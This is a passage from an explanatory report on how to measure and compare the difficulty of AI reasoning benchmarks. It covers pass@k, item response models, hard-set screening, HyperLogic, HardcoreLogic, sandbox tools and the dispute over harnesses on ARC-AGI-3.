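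The same paper found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of 37,400 tokens before answering the new problems, more than for any other dataset. This supports the claim that the problems are difficult without relying on the answer key. Length is an uncertain measure of difficulty, though, because a model may write at length about a flawed problem or give up early on a hard one. On the hardest third of HyperLogic's problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 73,400 tokens for correct answers and 9,500 for wrong ones.

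### Newer reference models change the results

*CHIMERA* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with only 4 billion parameters. It tested the model on CHIMERA's own problems and on four older mathematics and science datasets, sampling 10,000 to 30,000 problems from each of three and using all of the fourth. The model scored about 88% on three of the older datasets, 76% on the other and 37.5% on CHIMERA.

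In 2024, models with up to 72 billion parameters still averaged between 55% and 78% on the older logic datasets. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the newer ones because the datasets cover different subjects. But the newer comparison has a problem the older one didn't, since three datasets are practically tied at about 88% and the model's few remaining errors may be due more to wrong answer keys than to difficulty. CHIMERA's low score suggests more headroom, although its problems are also synthetic and some of their answer keys may be wrong. The model may also have been trained on the older datasets, which would widen the gap between its scores on those and on CHIMERA. Because the comparison uses only one reference model, it can't show whether CHIMERA separates better models from worse ones.

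Conclusions about which of two datasets is harder can also go out of date quickly. Llama3-70B scored 82.8% on LogicBench in the LogicPro comparison, while its successor Llama3.1-70B scored only 58.0% on SATBench, where guessing gives 50%. Judging by these two models, SATBench is much harder. But Wei and colleagues also tested the reasoning model o4-mini, which scored 89.4% on SATBench, more than any of the four models from 2024 scored on LogicBench, so SATBench may not be harder for reasoning models.

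Old reference models can still be useful for a first sorting of problems by difficulty. *RealMath* (2025) used older, weaker models to sort research-level mathematics problems this way. On the computer science problems, the newer DeepSeek-R1 solved all of the easy ones and 11.7% of the hard ones, while o3 solved 31.2% of the hard ones. Problems that the older models' results had grouped together as hard therefore separated the newer models.

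### A protocol for a sound comparison

1. **Specify the data.** Name the version of each dataset, the possible answers and how common each answer is. *Prove What You Can* (2026) does much of this for its logic tests, and reports the number of possible answers and the average number of premises for each.
2. **Draw a stratified sample with a fixed random seed.** Balance the answers and the number of steps where possible, and give every model the same questions. *Prove What You Can* uses 45 ProofWriter problems for each number of steps from one to five. Limit how many questions share a story, rule or exercise.
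3. **Choose the sample size in advance.** For scores around 70%, a five-point gap between two datasets reaches significance with about 650 independent questions from each. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five takes about 1,300.
4. **Use several current models.** Include different developers and at least one pair that clearly differs in ability on other tests. Leave out models that trained on one of the datasets, or report them separately.
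5. **State the conventions in the prompt.** Explain what to answer when the facts are insufficient, and give the confidence of any rule that has exceptions. Allow enough tokens for a full solution and report how many answers reach the limit.
6. **Check the grading and the keys.** Use a program to grade fixed answers. Have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions and of the answer keys in every dataset, including questions that the models got right.
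7. **Report more than one average.** Give the raw and chance-corrected accuracy of each model, the accuracy for each answer and stratum, and the gaps between models with their standard errors. Several attempts at each problem can then show whether a low average comes from many moderately hard problems or from a few that no model can solve.
8. **Name the reference models in the conclusion.** The scores from 2024 support the statement that four open models gave the fewest correct answers on LogicPro. They don't support the statement that LogicPro requires the hardest reasoning.

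## Measuring difficulty problem by problem

A model can average 50% on a test by always solving half of the problems and never solving the rest, or by solving every problem half the time. Given eight independent attempts at each problem, it would solve 50% of the problems at least once in the first case. In the second case it would solve 99.6%, because the probability that all eight attempts at a problem fail is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256.

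If a perfect solver could get 100%, both tests have 50 points of headroom. To gain those points on the all-or-nothing test, the model has to solve problems it currently can't. On the fifty-fifty test, it only has to find the right answers more consistently. The average can't show which is needed, so testers have to look at each problem separately.

### Pass rate and pass@k

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of repeated attempts that it gets right. Testers have to sample these attempts, since greedy decoding would give the same answer every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

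pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

In practice, testers don't know p, only that c out of n attempts were right. Using c/n in place of p gives results that are too low on average when k is above 1. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use an estimate without this bias:

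pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right and k is 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, while the first formula with p = 2/8 would give 0.68.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's pass rate on a single problem. A model with a true pass rate of 31% still has a 5% chance of failing all eight, so it may fairly often solve a problem that it never solved in the test.

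Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, suggest reporting how many problems a model solves at a chosen level of reliability. They illustrate this with two imaginary models that score 50% in the two ways described above:

| Measure | All-or-nothing | Fifty-fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Problems with a pass rate of at least 20% | 50% | 100% |
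| Problems with a pass rate of at least 80% | 50% | 0% |

Pass@k scores the fifty-fifty pattern higher at every k above 1, even though that model solves no problem reliably. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the share of problems solved at each success-rate threshold, and that low thresholds get most of the weight when k is large. At k = 256, thresholds below 1% get 92% of the weight.

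### Why pass@k misleads on yes/no questions

Pass@k is unsuitable for LogicBench and for most of BBH's multiple-choice tasks because random guessing scores too high. Guessing on yes/no questions gives a pass@8 of 99.6%, while a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and gives the same answers every time has a pass@8 of only 90%. Guessing on questions with four options also gives a pass@8 of 90%.

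Questions without listed options can have the same weakness if only a few answers are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. The model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those 30 answers would already give a pass@128 of 98.7%.

Pass rates are still informative on yes/no questions. A rate near 50% suggests that the model is guessing. A rate near zero means that the model consistently contradicts the answer key, so either it makes a systematic mistake or the key is wrong. A rate near 100% is good evidence that the model can solve the question, unless it favours that answer whatever the question.

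### Does a high pass@k show reasoning ability?

The choice between accuracy and pass@k has led to a dispute about how reasoning models improve. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and training makes successful attempts more likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. Yue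 and colleagues concluded that the training helps models find solutions they could already produce, but does not give them new reasoning abilities.

Because the base models might have got many answers right by luck, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the visual tests and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with pass rates above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

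Wen and colleagues still attribute much of the effect to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also sound, as judged by a smaller reasoning model. By this standard, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored lower than its trained version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. On MATH-500 and another competition the gap was small, because the base model solved most problems soundly within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

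The two groups disagree about how often base models reason correctly on AIME. The hand check covered too few AIME problems to settle this, and the automatic judge, which has only 8 billion parameters, makes mistakes. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives some support to Yue and colleagues, since its hand inspection found valid reasoning behind most correct answers, especially at larger k.

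Dragoi and colleagues show how much the comparison between a model before and after training changes with the required reliability. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problems that differed somewhat from those used in training. Before training, it solved 14.9% of the problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1% at least four times in five. Training with GRPO, a common algorithm, raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%. The original model's advantage when allowed very many attempts per problem came from problems it almost never solved.

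Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that even a real drop in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. During training, a model often makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 any further, but it can make the model's answers less varied and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised average accuracy on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

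Chen and colleagues also found that the model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. This alone is weak evidence of new ability, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.1% would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The model could already have been able to solve some of these problems. A second experiment is more convincing because they trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

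Two other papers help explain how a model can start solving some problems and stop solving others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups problems by how often the base model solves them. It traces the losses to problems that model rarely solves, where training may reinforce a wrong approach before the model happens on a right one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can become able to solve long problems by getting better at familiar steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a thirty-step problem about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than once in five. Its pass@8 on that problem rises from 1% to 86%, although it has learned no new kind of step.

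A high pass@k is good evidence that a model can already solve a problem, but only if the answer is hard to guess.

### Screening with a reference model

Testers can also use pass rates to pick out the hard problems in a test. They run a reference model several times on every problem and keep the ones it usually gets wrong. Kazemi and colleagues used reference models in a related way to build their successor to BBH.

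In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied this method to LogiEval, their collection of 6,235 questions from law-school, business-school, civil-service and similar exams. Seven reasoning models from 2025 scored between 78.7% and 81.4%. To make a harder version, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, each question three times. They kept the 1,617 questions it got wrong at least twice and called this set LogiEval-Hard.

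The paper gives detailed results on the new set for only one larger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 38.0%, compared with 80.8% on all of LogiEval. The paper says that Gemini also failed 82.3% of the problems the small model failed, but a score of 38.0% means that it failed only 62.0% of them.

The higher figure may be the share of Gemini's errors that were on questions the small model had usually failed. Gemini got 1,003 questions wrong on LogiEval-Hard, which contains those questions, and its overall score implies about 1,200 errors on the full test. That puts the share at about 84%, and Gemini missed only about 4% of the other questions. These estimates are rough, because Gemini's scores on the separate tasks imply a slightly lower overall score. But they show that a small model's failures can predict quite well where a larger one will fail.

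The paper's claim that these questions are hard for all models has less support. It reports that all seven models missed 18.3% of LogiEval, but based on the best score on each task, they could all have missed at most 14.5%. The newest model tested also dates from spring 2025, so the results don't show whether the questions are still hard for the best models of late 2026.

Gemini got only 28.0% right on textual entailment, which makes up 982 of the 1,617 questions in LogiEval-Hard. This is suspiciously low, because most questions in the benchmark have three options and random guessing would get about 33% right. Gemini must often have chosen the same wrong answer as the small model. The two models may share a weakness, or they may share a reasonable interpretation that the answer key marks wrong. For example, the paper's instructions for annotators label the conclusion "Penguins fly" as invalid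 given the premise "All birds fly", presumably because the premise doesn't say that penguins are birds. A model that takes this fact for granted would call the conclusion valid.

### How selection distorts difficulty

A problem can end up in a hard set because the reference model failed it by chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 equally difficult problems, and the model solves each with probability 80%. In three attempts at each problem, it will get about 104 of them wrong at least twice. Its score on those 104 problems is about 31% in these attempts, but it will score about 80% if it tries them again, although neither the problems nor the model has changed.

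The effect is smaller when problems really differ in difficulty. If the model solves 800 of the problems 95% of the time and the other 200 only 20% of the time, the same rule selects about 185, almost all of them from the hard group. The model's score on these rises from 15% during selection to 22% on a second run.

Testers should therefore discard the attempts they used for selection and run the reference model again. Otherwise they might mistake the rebound for progress when they test the model's successor. Gemini's 38.0% doesn't have this problem, because the selection didn't use Gemini's answers. But a hard set is still biased against its reference model, since an equally able model with different weaknesses will score higher on it.

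Screening also concentrates wrong answer keys. Suppose that 3% of LogiEval's keys, or 187, are wrong, and that good models never match them. All 187 questions would then end up in LogiEval-Hard and make up 12% of its 1,617 questions. If a second screening kept only the 1,003 questions that Gemini also missed, the share would rise to 19%. Each screening with a better model removes sound questions and keeps those with wrong keys, so a set that no model can solve may consist mostly of errors. Liu and colleagues don't report rechecking the answers to the questions they selected, so it's unclear how much of LogiEval-Hard's apparent headroom is real.

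### Item response models

A pass rate describes how difficult a problem is for one model. An item response model uses the results of many language models to estimate the difficulty of every problem and the ability of every model on the same scale. Psychologists developed the method for exams taken by people. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability θ answers a problem correctly with probability

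P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the problem's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. With b = 2 and a = 1, a model of ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time and a model of ability 4 succeeds 88% of the time. If a is 3 instead, the two probabilities are 0.2% and 99.8%. A problem whose discrimination is near zero is almost useless for measuring ability, because strong and weak models do about equally well on it. Many such problems have wrong answer keys.

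The formula can be adapted to multiple-choice questions by adding the chance level c:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

On a yes/no question, a model whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds 75% of the time.

A problem's information is the amount it reveals about a model's ability. In the two-parameter version, it equals a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50% and almost zero when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail. Summing the information from all problems at each level of ability gives the test's information curve. The standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

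For example, a test of 500 problems that all have b = 0 and a = 1 would measure three models with these precisions:

| Ability | Expected score | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 125 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.6 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.55 |

The test measures the strongest model about six times less precisely than the weakest. Fifty new problems with a difficulty of 5 would add 12.5 units of information about the strongest model, nearly four times what the original 500 provide. The information curve therefore shows whether a test still has problems whose difficulty is close to the best models' ability.

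The curve can also be low for the best models when their scores are far from 100%. On a stagnant test, the remaining problems may be much too hard for all of these models, or may have such low discrimination that better models are no more likely to solve them. The curve shows that the test can't separate the models, but someone has to read the problems to find out why.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use item response models to choose different questions for different language models. Their method works like a computerised exam that becomes harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one:

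1. Fit a two-parameter model to existing results. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 language models and six benchmarks from an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a separate fit for each benchmark.
2. Give the new model a question and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the unused question with the most information at that estimated ability.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the model has answered the planned number of questions.

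They tested the method on six models during pre-training, when developers want to know whether a model is still improving. Each model had between 61 and 94 saved versions from different stages of training. The table compares the method with accuracy on randomly chosen questions, averaged over all models and benchmarks:

| Questions | Method | Rank error | Fluctuation | Agreement with training order |
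|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Fluid | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Random | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Fluid | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Random | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Fluid | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

Rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on another benchmark for the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score jumps between successive versions of a model, relative to the score's overall change. The last column is the rank correlation between the versions' order in training and their scores, which should be close to 1 if the model keeps improving and the test can detect it.

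With only 10 questions, the method ranked models almost as well as accuracy on 500 random questions did. To find out why, Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability from randomly chosen questions. Using ability instead of accuracy produced most of the improvement in ranking, and choosing the questions adaptively produced most of the reduction in fluctuation.

The method can also reveal progress that accuracy doesn't show. In the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, the model's accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, showed no clear improvement, but its estimated ability on 500 chosen questions kept rising. Part of the apparent saturation therefore came from how the testers selected and weighted the questions. The method also avoids many faulty questions, because their discrimination tends to be low. On MMLU, its selections of 100 questions contained an average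 of 0.01 known labelling errors, compared with 0.75 in random selections.

Hofmann and colleagues had plenty of questions that were hard for these partly trained models. When a frontier model solves nearly everything on a benchmark, choosing questions better can help only if the benchmark still contains hard enough ones.

### One scale for tests of different difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each language model a single ability score. This lets us compare models evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have been evaluated on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

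Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 90% on the easier benchmark and 10% on the harder one. The two-parameter formula places the model's ability 2.2 units above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the harder one's, so the difficulties are 4.4 units apart. If a second model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, we can estimate that it would score about 99% on the easier one without testing it there. The index combines many cases where the same model has taken more than one benchmark, so it depends less on any one score.

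Epoch's figures also show that the upper limit of a strong model's ability is hard to determine. In a version of the index with models released up to June 2026:

| Model | Index | Interval | Distance down | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

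The intervals extend much further upwards than downwards, and the difference is greatest for the strongest model. One would expect this if the tests contain many problems that GPT-5.5 Pro can solve but few hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

### Is there a single ability to measure?

Both methods describe a model with one number, either per test or for all tests together. This is misleading if the number combines skills that don't improve together. Kearns examined results from 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks and found that models that did well on one task usually did well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. But the correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling facts from a list or table, and only 0.11 between judging sentences about sports and working out who is lying.

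In a standard statistical analysis, one general factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor was associated with the number of parameters, so Kearns argued that it mostly reflected model size rather than reasoning ability. He then built a statistical model that included size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Three large factors replaced the general one and explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, judgements about language and common sense, and reasoning that requires keeping track of many steps.

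However, the S-shaped curve alone produced almost the same result. Without any information about size, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor therefore seems to have depended largely on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line. It could still have been an ability despite its association with size, since larger models may be better at many kinds of reasoning.

The evidence for several abilities rather than one is suggestive but not conclusive. Kearns used his factors to predict the best models' scores on tasks he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they gave each model several abilities within a benchmark than when they gave it one. But fitting a single ability across all six of their benchmarks also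 worked less well than fitting each benchmark separately.

These results are a reason to report ability on BBH separately for groups of related tasks. A model could have almost no headroom left in counting objects but plenty in tracking a long series of swaps, and a single information curve would hide this.

### When a model solves everything

Item response models can't determine the ability of a system that gets every problem right. The higher its assumed ability, the more likely a perfect score becomes, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. On the example test of 500 problems with b = 0 and a = 1, a perfect score suggests an ability of at least about 5.1, since a weaker model would achieve it less than 5% of the time, but it sets no upper limit. Hofmann and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by assuming that extreme abilities are unlikely, and for a perfect score this assumption largely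 determines the estimate.

At the other end of the scale, problems that no model has solved all get roughly the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, because the existing results can't show which is hardest. A new model that solves half of them would be better than its predecessors, but the old estimates couldn't show by how much. Testers have to refit the item response model as stronger language models appear, and add harder problems with carefully checked answers once those models solve everything on the test.

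## Building harder tests and how long they stay hard

Test makers can restore headroom by making old tasks harder, writing new problems, or changing the rules of familiar puzzles. All three methods lower scores, but a lower score doesn't always mean the reasoning is harder. The text may be longer, the marking stricter, or the search too large to do without a computer. The new headroom can also disappear within months.

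### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. They revised each new task until two reference models, one general-purpose and one trained for reasoning, both scored below 70% on it. Their first replacement for the Boolean expressions task failed, so they redesigned it.

The 70% rule guarantees some headroom only for the two reference models, but the other models of early 2025 also had plenty. How much depends on which mean one uses:

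| | Best general-purpose model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 9.8% | 44.8% |
| Plain average | 23.9% | 54.2% |

If a perfect solver could get 100%, the best reasoning model had 55 points of headroom by the harmonic mean and 46 by the plain average. Its score was 4.6 times the general-purpose model's by the harmonic mean, but only 2.3 times by the plain average. The preprint's abstract gives the harmonic means, while the abstract of the July 2025 conference version gives the plain averages. A reader who compares a figure from one abstract with a figure from the other could see a large improvement where there was none.

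The harmonic mean can also change sharply because of one task. Suppose a model scores 60% on 22 tasks and 2% on the last one. Its plain average is 57.5% and its harmonic mean is 26.5%. If it then improves from 2% to 10% on that one task, the plain average rises by 0.3 points and the harmonic mean by 23 points. This sensitivity helps show whether a model has a serious weakness anywhere, but a single task with a faulty answer key or an awkward answer format could make the whole test look far from solved.

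### HyperLogic's new problems

LogicBench, SATBench and ZebraLogic all start from a formal structure and turn it into text. This makes the answer easy to compute, but the text is written to fit one formalisation, so a solver has less work in deciding how to represent the problem. HyperLogic works in the opposite direction, starting from text. Undergraduates who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short seed problems in Chinese, and AI agents then rewrote them to be harder, without having to solve them.

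GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated the finished problems into code, which logic solvers ran to get the answers. After a human expert's review, the team released a problem only if both corrected translations gave the same answer. This method can produce problems that the models involved can't solve themselves.

The resulting Base set has 195 problems with an average of 4.7 sub-questions each. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets every sub-question right. The team tested seven models from the summer of 2026:

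| Model | Seeds | Base, single sub-questions | Base, whole problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 92.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 88.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0% | 82.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 81.2% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 67.2% | 45.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8% | 73.2% | 44.6% |

The seven models score within 6 points of each other on the seeds but are spread over 33 points on whole Base problems, so the rewriting made the test much better at distinguishing models. The test doesn't separate the top two, whose 3.4-point gap is less than one standard error, but Claude Opus 5 is 16.3 points ahead of Kimi K3, or about 3.5 standard errors.

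Much of the headroom for the two leading models comes from the scoring rule, which fails a whole problem for one mistake. Their scores fall only because of this rule, since they answer individual sub-questions about as accurately as they answered the seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol got just one sub-question wrong in 70% of the problems it failed. Its headroom is 22 points when whole problems are scored and 7 points when sub-questions are scored separately. For GLM-5.3 and Doubao, however, the sub-questions themselves are harder than the seeds.

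The two highest-scoring models also translated the problems for the answer key. They may be the best of the seven, but if both mistranslated a rule in the same way and the expert missed the error, the wrong answer would count in their favour and against the other five.

### What the added difficulty measures

The rewriting made HyperLogic's problems harder by adding branches to follow, irrelevant clues that look important, and several names for the same person or thing. It also made them much longer. The background to a Base problem averages about 3,300 Chinese characters, very roughly 2,000 English words. A low score could therefore come from trouble with reading, keeping track of details, or inference.

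The team had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. Between 50% and 64% of each tested model's errors came from failing to list exactly the cases the rules allow, and 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule. Most models left out valid cases much more often than they included invalid ones. If the sorting is reliable, this suggests that the models find it harder to keep track of possibilities than to understand the text.

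The number of possibilities doesn't explain all the errors, though. GLM-5.3's error rate was 2.3 times as high on questions with many cases to list or count as on those with few. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was only half as high on the many-case questions as on those with few, so its remaining errors must have another source.

In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the sources of difficulty by altering familiar puzzles. They made 5,250 variants of ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and ZebraLogic's grid puzzles. Some variants have a larger search space, for example because fewer digits are filled in at the start. Others have constraints that interact more, as when a clue that places one house directly after another is changed to place it anywhere after. A puzzle may also have an unfamiliar form, such as a Sudoku with letters or irregular regions, or an extra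 rule, such as no repeats on the diagonals.

All 21 models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, did worse on the variants than on the originals. Liang and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how many percentage points each kind of change cost the open models. These are the results for five games, with a dash where they didn't make that kind of change:

| Game | Larger search space | Harder constraints | Unfamiliar form | Changed rules |
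|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario (filling a grid with two symbols) | −74.1 | −2.5 | – | – |
| Sudoku | −39.1 | – | −23.1 | −14.0 |
| ZebraLogic | – | −33.6 | – | – |
| Minesweeper | −25.5 | – | −0.1 | −29.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | – | −22.5 | – |

A larger search space generally had the greatest effect. This may be partly because the test limited reasoning to 32,768 tokens and counted unfinished attempts as wrong. On the hardest third of HyperLogic's Base problems, five of the seven models needed more tokens than that for a typical correct answer.

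Minesweeper gives the best evidence that a new rule can be hard in itself. In the usual game, a number shows how many of the neighbouring squares contain mines. In one variant, it shows how many separate clusters those mines form. Liang and colleagues added more clues to the variant puzzles, so a conventional solver has to guess less often than in the original game. Models still did much worse on the variant.

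The paper concludes that models rely heavily on memorised patterns. That is plausible, but the cluster rule also takes more work to apply, because the solver has to check which mines touch each other. The changed rules in the other games also required more search. Liang and colleagues could better separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from that of added search by giving the models several solved examples of each new rule. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, most of the gap should close.

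They also included puzzles that have no solution, and read samples of the answers that correctly called a puzzle unsolvable. The stronger models had usually given a valid reason, while MiniMax-M1, the weakest model overall, had more often just failed to find a solution. A weak model can therefore score points on these puzzles without showing that they are unsolvable.

### How tools change the headroom

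HyperLogic also has a Hard set, made by rewriting some of the Base problems again. Its 100 problems have so many interacting possibilities that a model can't realistically go through them in its chain of thought. The team tested the models both with a single direct answer and with a sandbox, a computer environment in which they could write and run code for up to three hours:

| Model | Direct answer | With a sandbox | Gain |
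|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 40.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 26.6 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 27.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 16.7 points |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 37.3 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 17.7 points |

If a perfect solver could get 100%, Claude Opus 5 has 84 points of headroom without tools and 44 with them. Kimi K3 rises from sixth place to second, although 100 problems are too few to rank it reliably against GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

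Most models used the sandbox to write simple Python programs that list the possible combinations and discard those that break a rule. The computer does the search, so the model mainly has to translate the problem into code correctly. The direct score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model understands these problems. But the gain isn't entirely due to the code, because a model in the sandbox also works in many steps and can check its results, while a direct answer is a single call.

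Better tools don't always help. The team also gave the models the logic library that had produced the answer key, along with its manual. Five models improved by up to 10.6 points, but Grok 4.6 lost 1.0 point and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 6.0. The library gives an exact answer to whatever problem the model enters, even if the model has mistranslated a rule.

The setup can matter even when a model has no extra tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). The standard harness is the same for every developer and keeps only what the model writes in its notes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's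 private reasoning between moves and condense older parts of a long conversation.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted harness, the model saturates the test, and reasoning effort hardly affects its score. With the standard harness, the same model has at least 37 points of headroom on the same games, and the effort setting changes its score by up to 45 points. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one in November 2026, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

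OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls ARC-AGI-3 saturated based on the 99.9% score. There is a reasonable case for using that figure. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that its models are trained to keep their private reasoning and that its products preserve it. ARC Prize's harness for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol discarded this reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation. The model had trouble learning from its own moves, and its official score was only 7.8%.

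According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons between developers require a standard setup without special settings. It now publishes both the adapted and standard scores. The adapted score is the better guide to what people can do with the product, while the standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. The standard setup can still favour a developer whose models were trained to work in a similar way.

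### How quickly the headroom went

BIG-Bench Extra Hard lost a large part of its headroom in little more than a year. Google DeepMind gives these scores for its Gemma models, which anyone can download. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026:

| Model | Parameters | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, without reasoning | 27 billion | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion | 33.1% |
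| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25 billion (3.8 billion active) | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 74.4% |

The model card doesn't state which mean it uses, but its 19.3% for Gemma 3 is almost certainly a plain average, because Kazemi and colleagues had measured 18.8% for that model by the plain average and 4.9% by the harmonic mean. The 74.4% should therefore be compared with the 54.2% of early 2025, not the better-known 44.8%. By the plain average, the distance to 100% shrank from 46 points to 26. Gemma 4 12B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, nearly matches the best reasoning model of early 2025.

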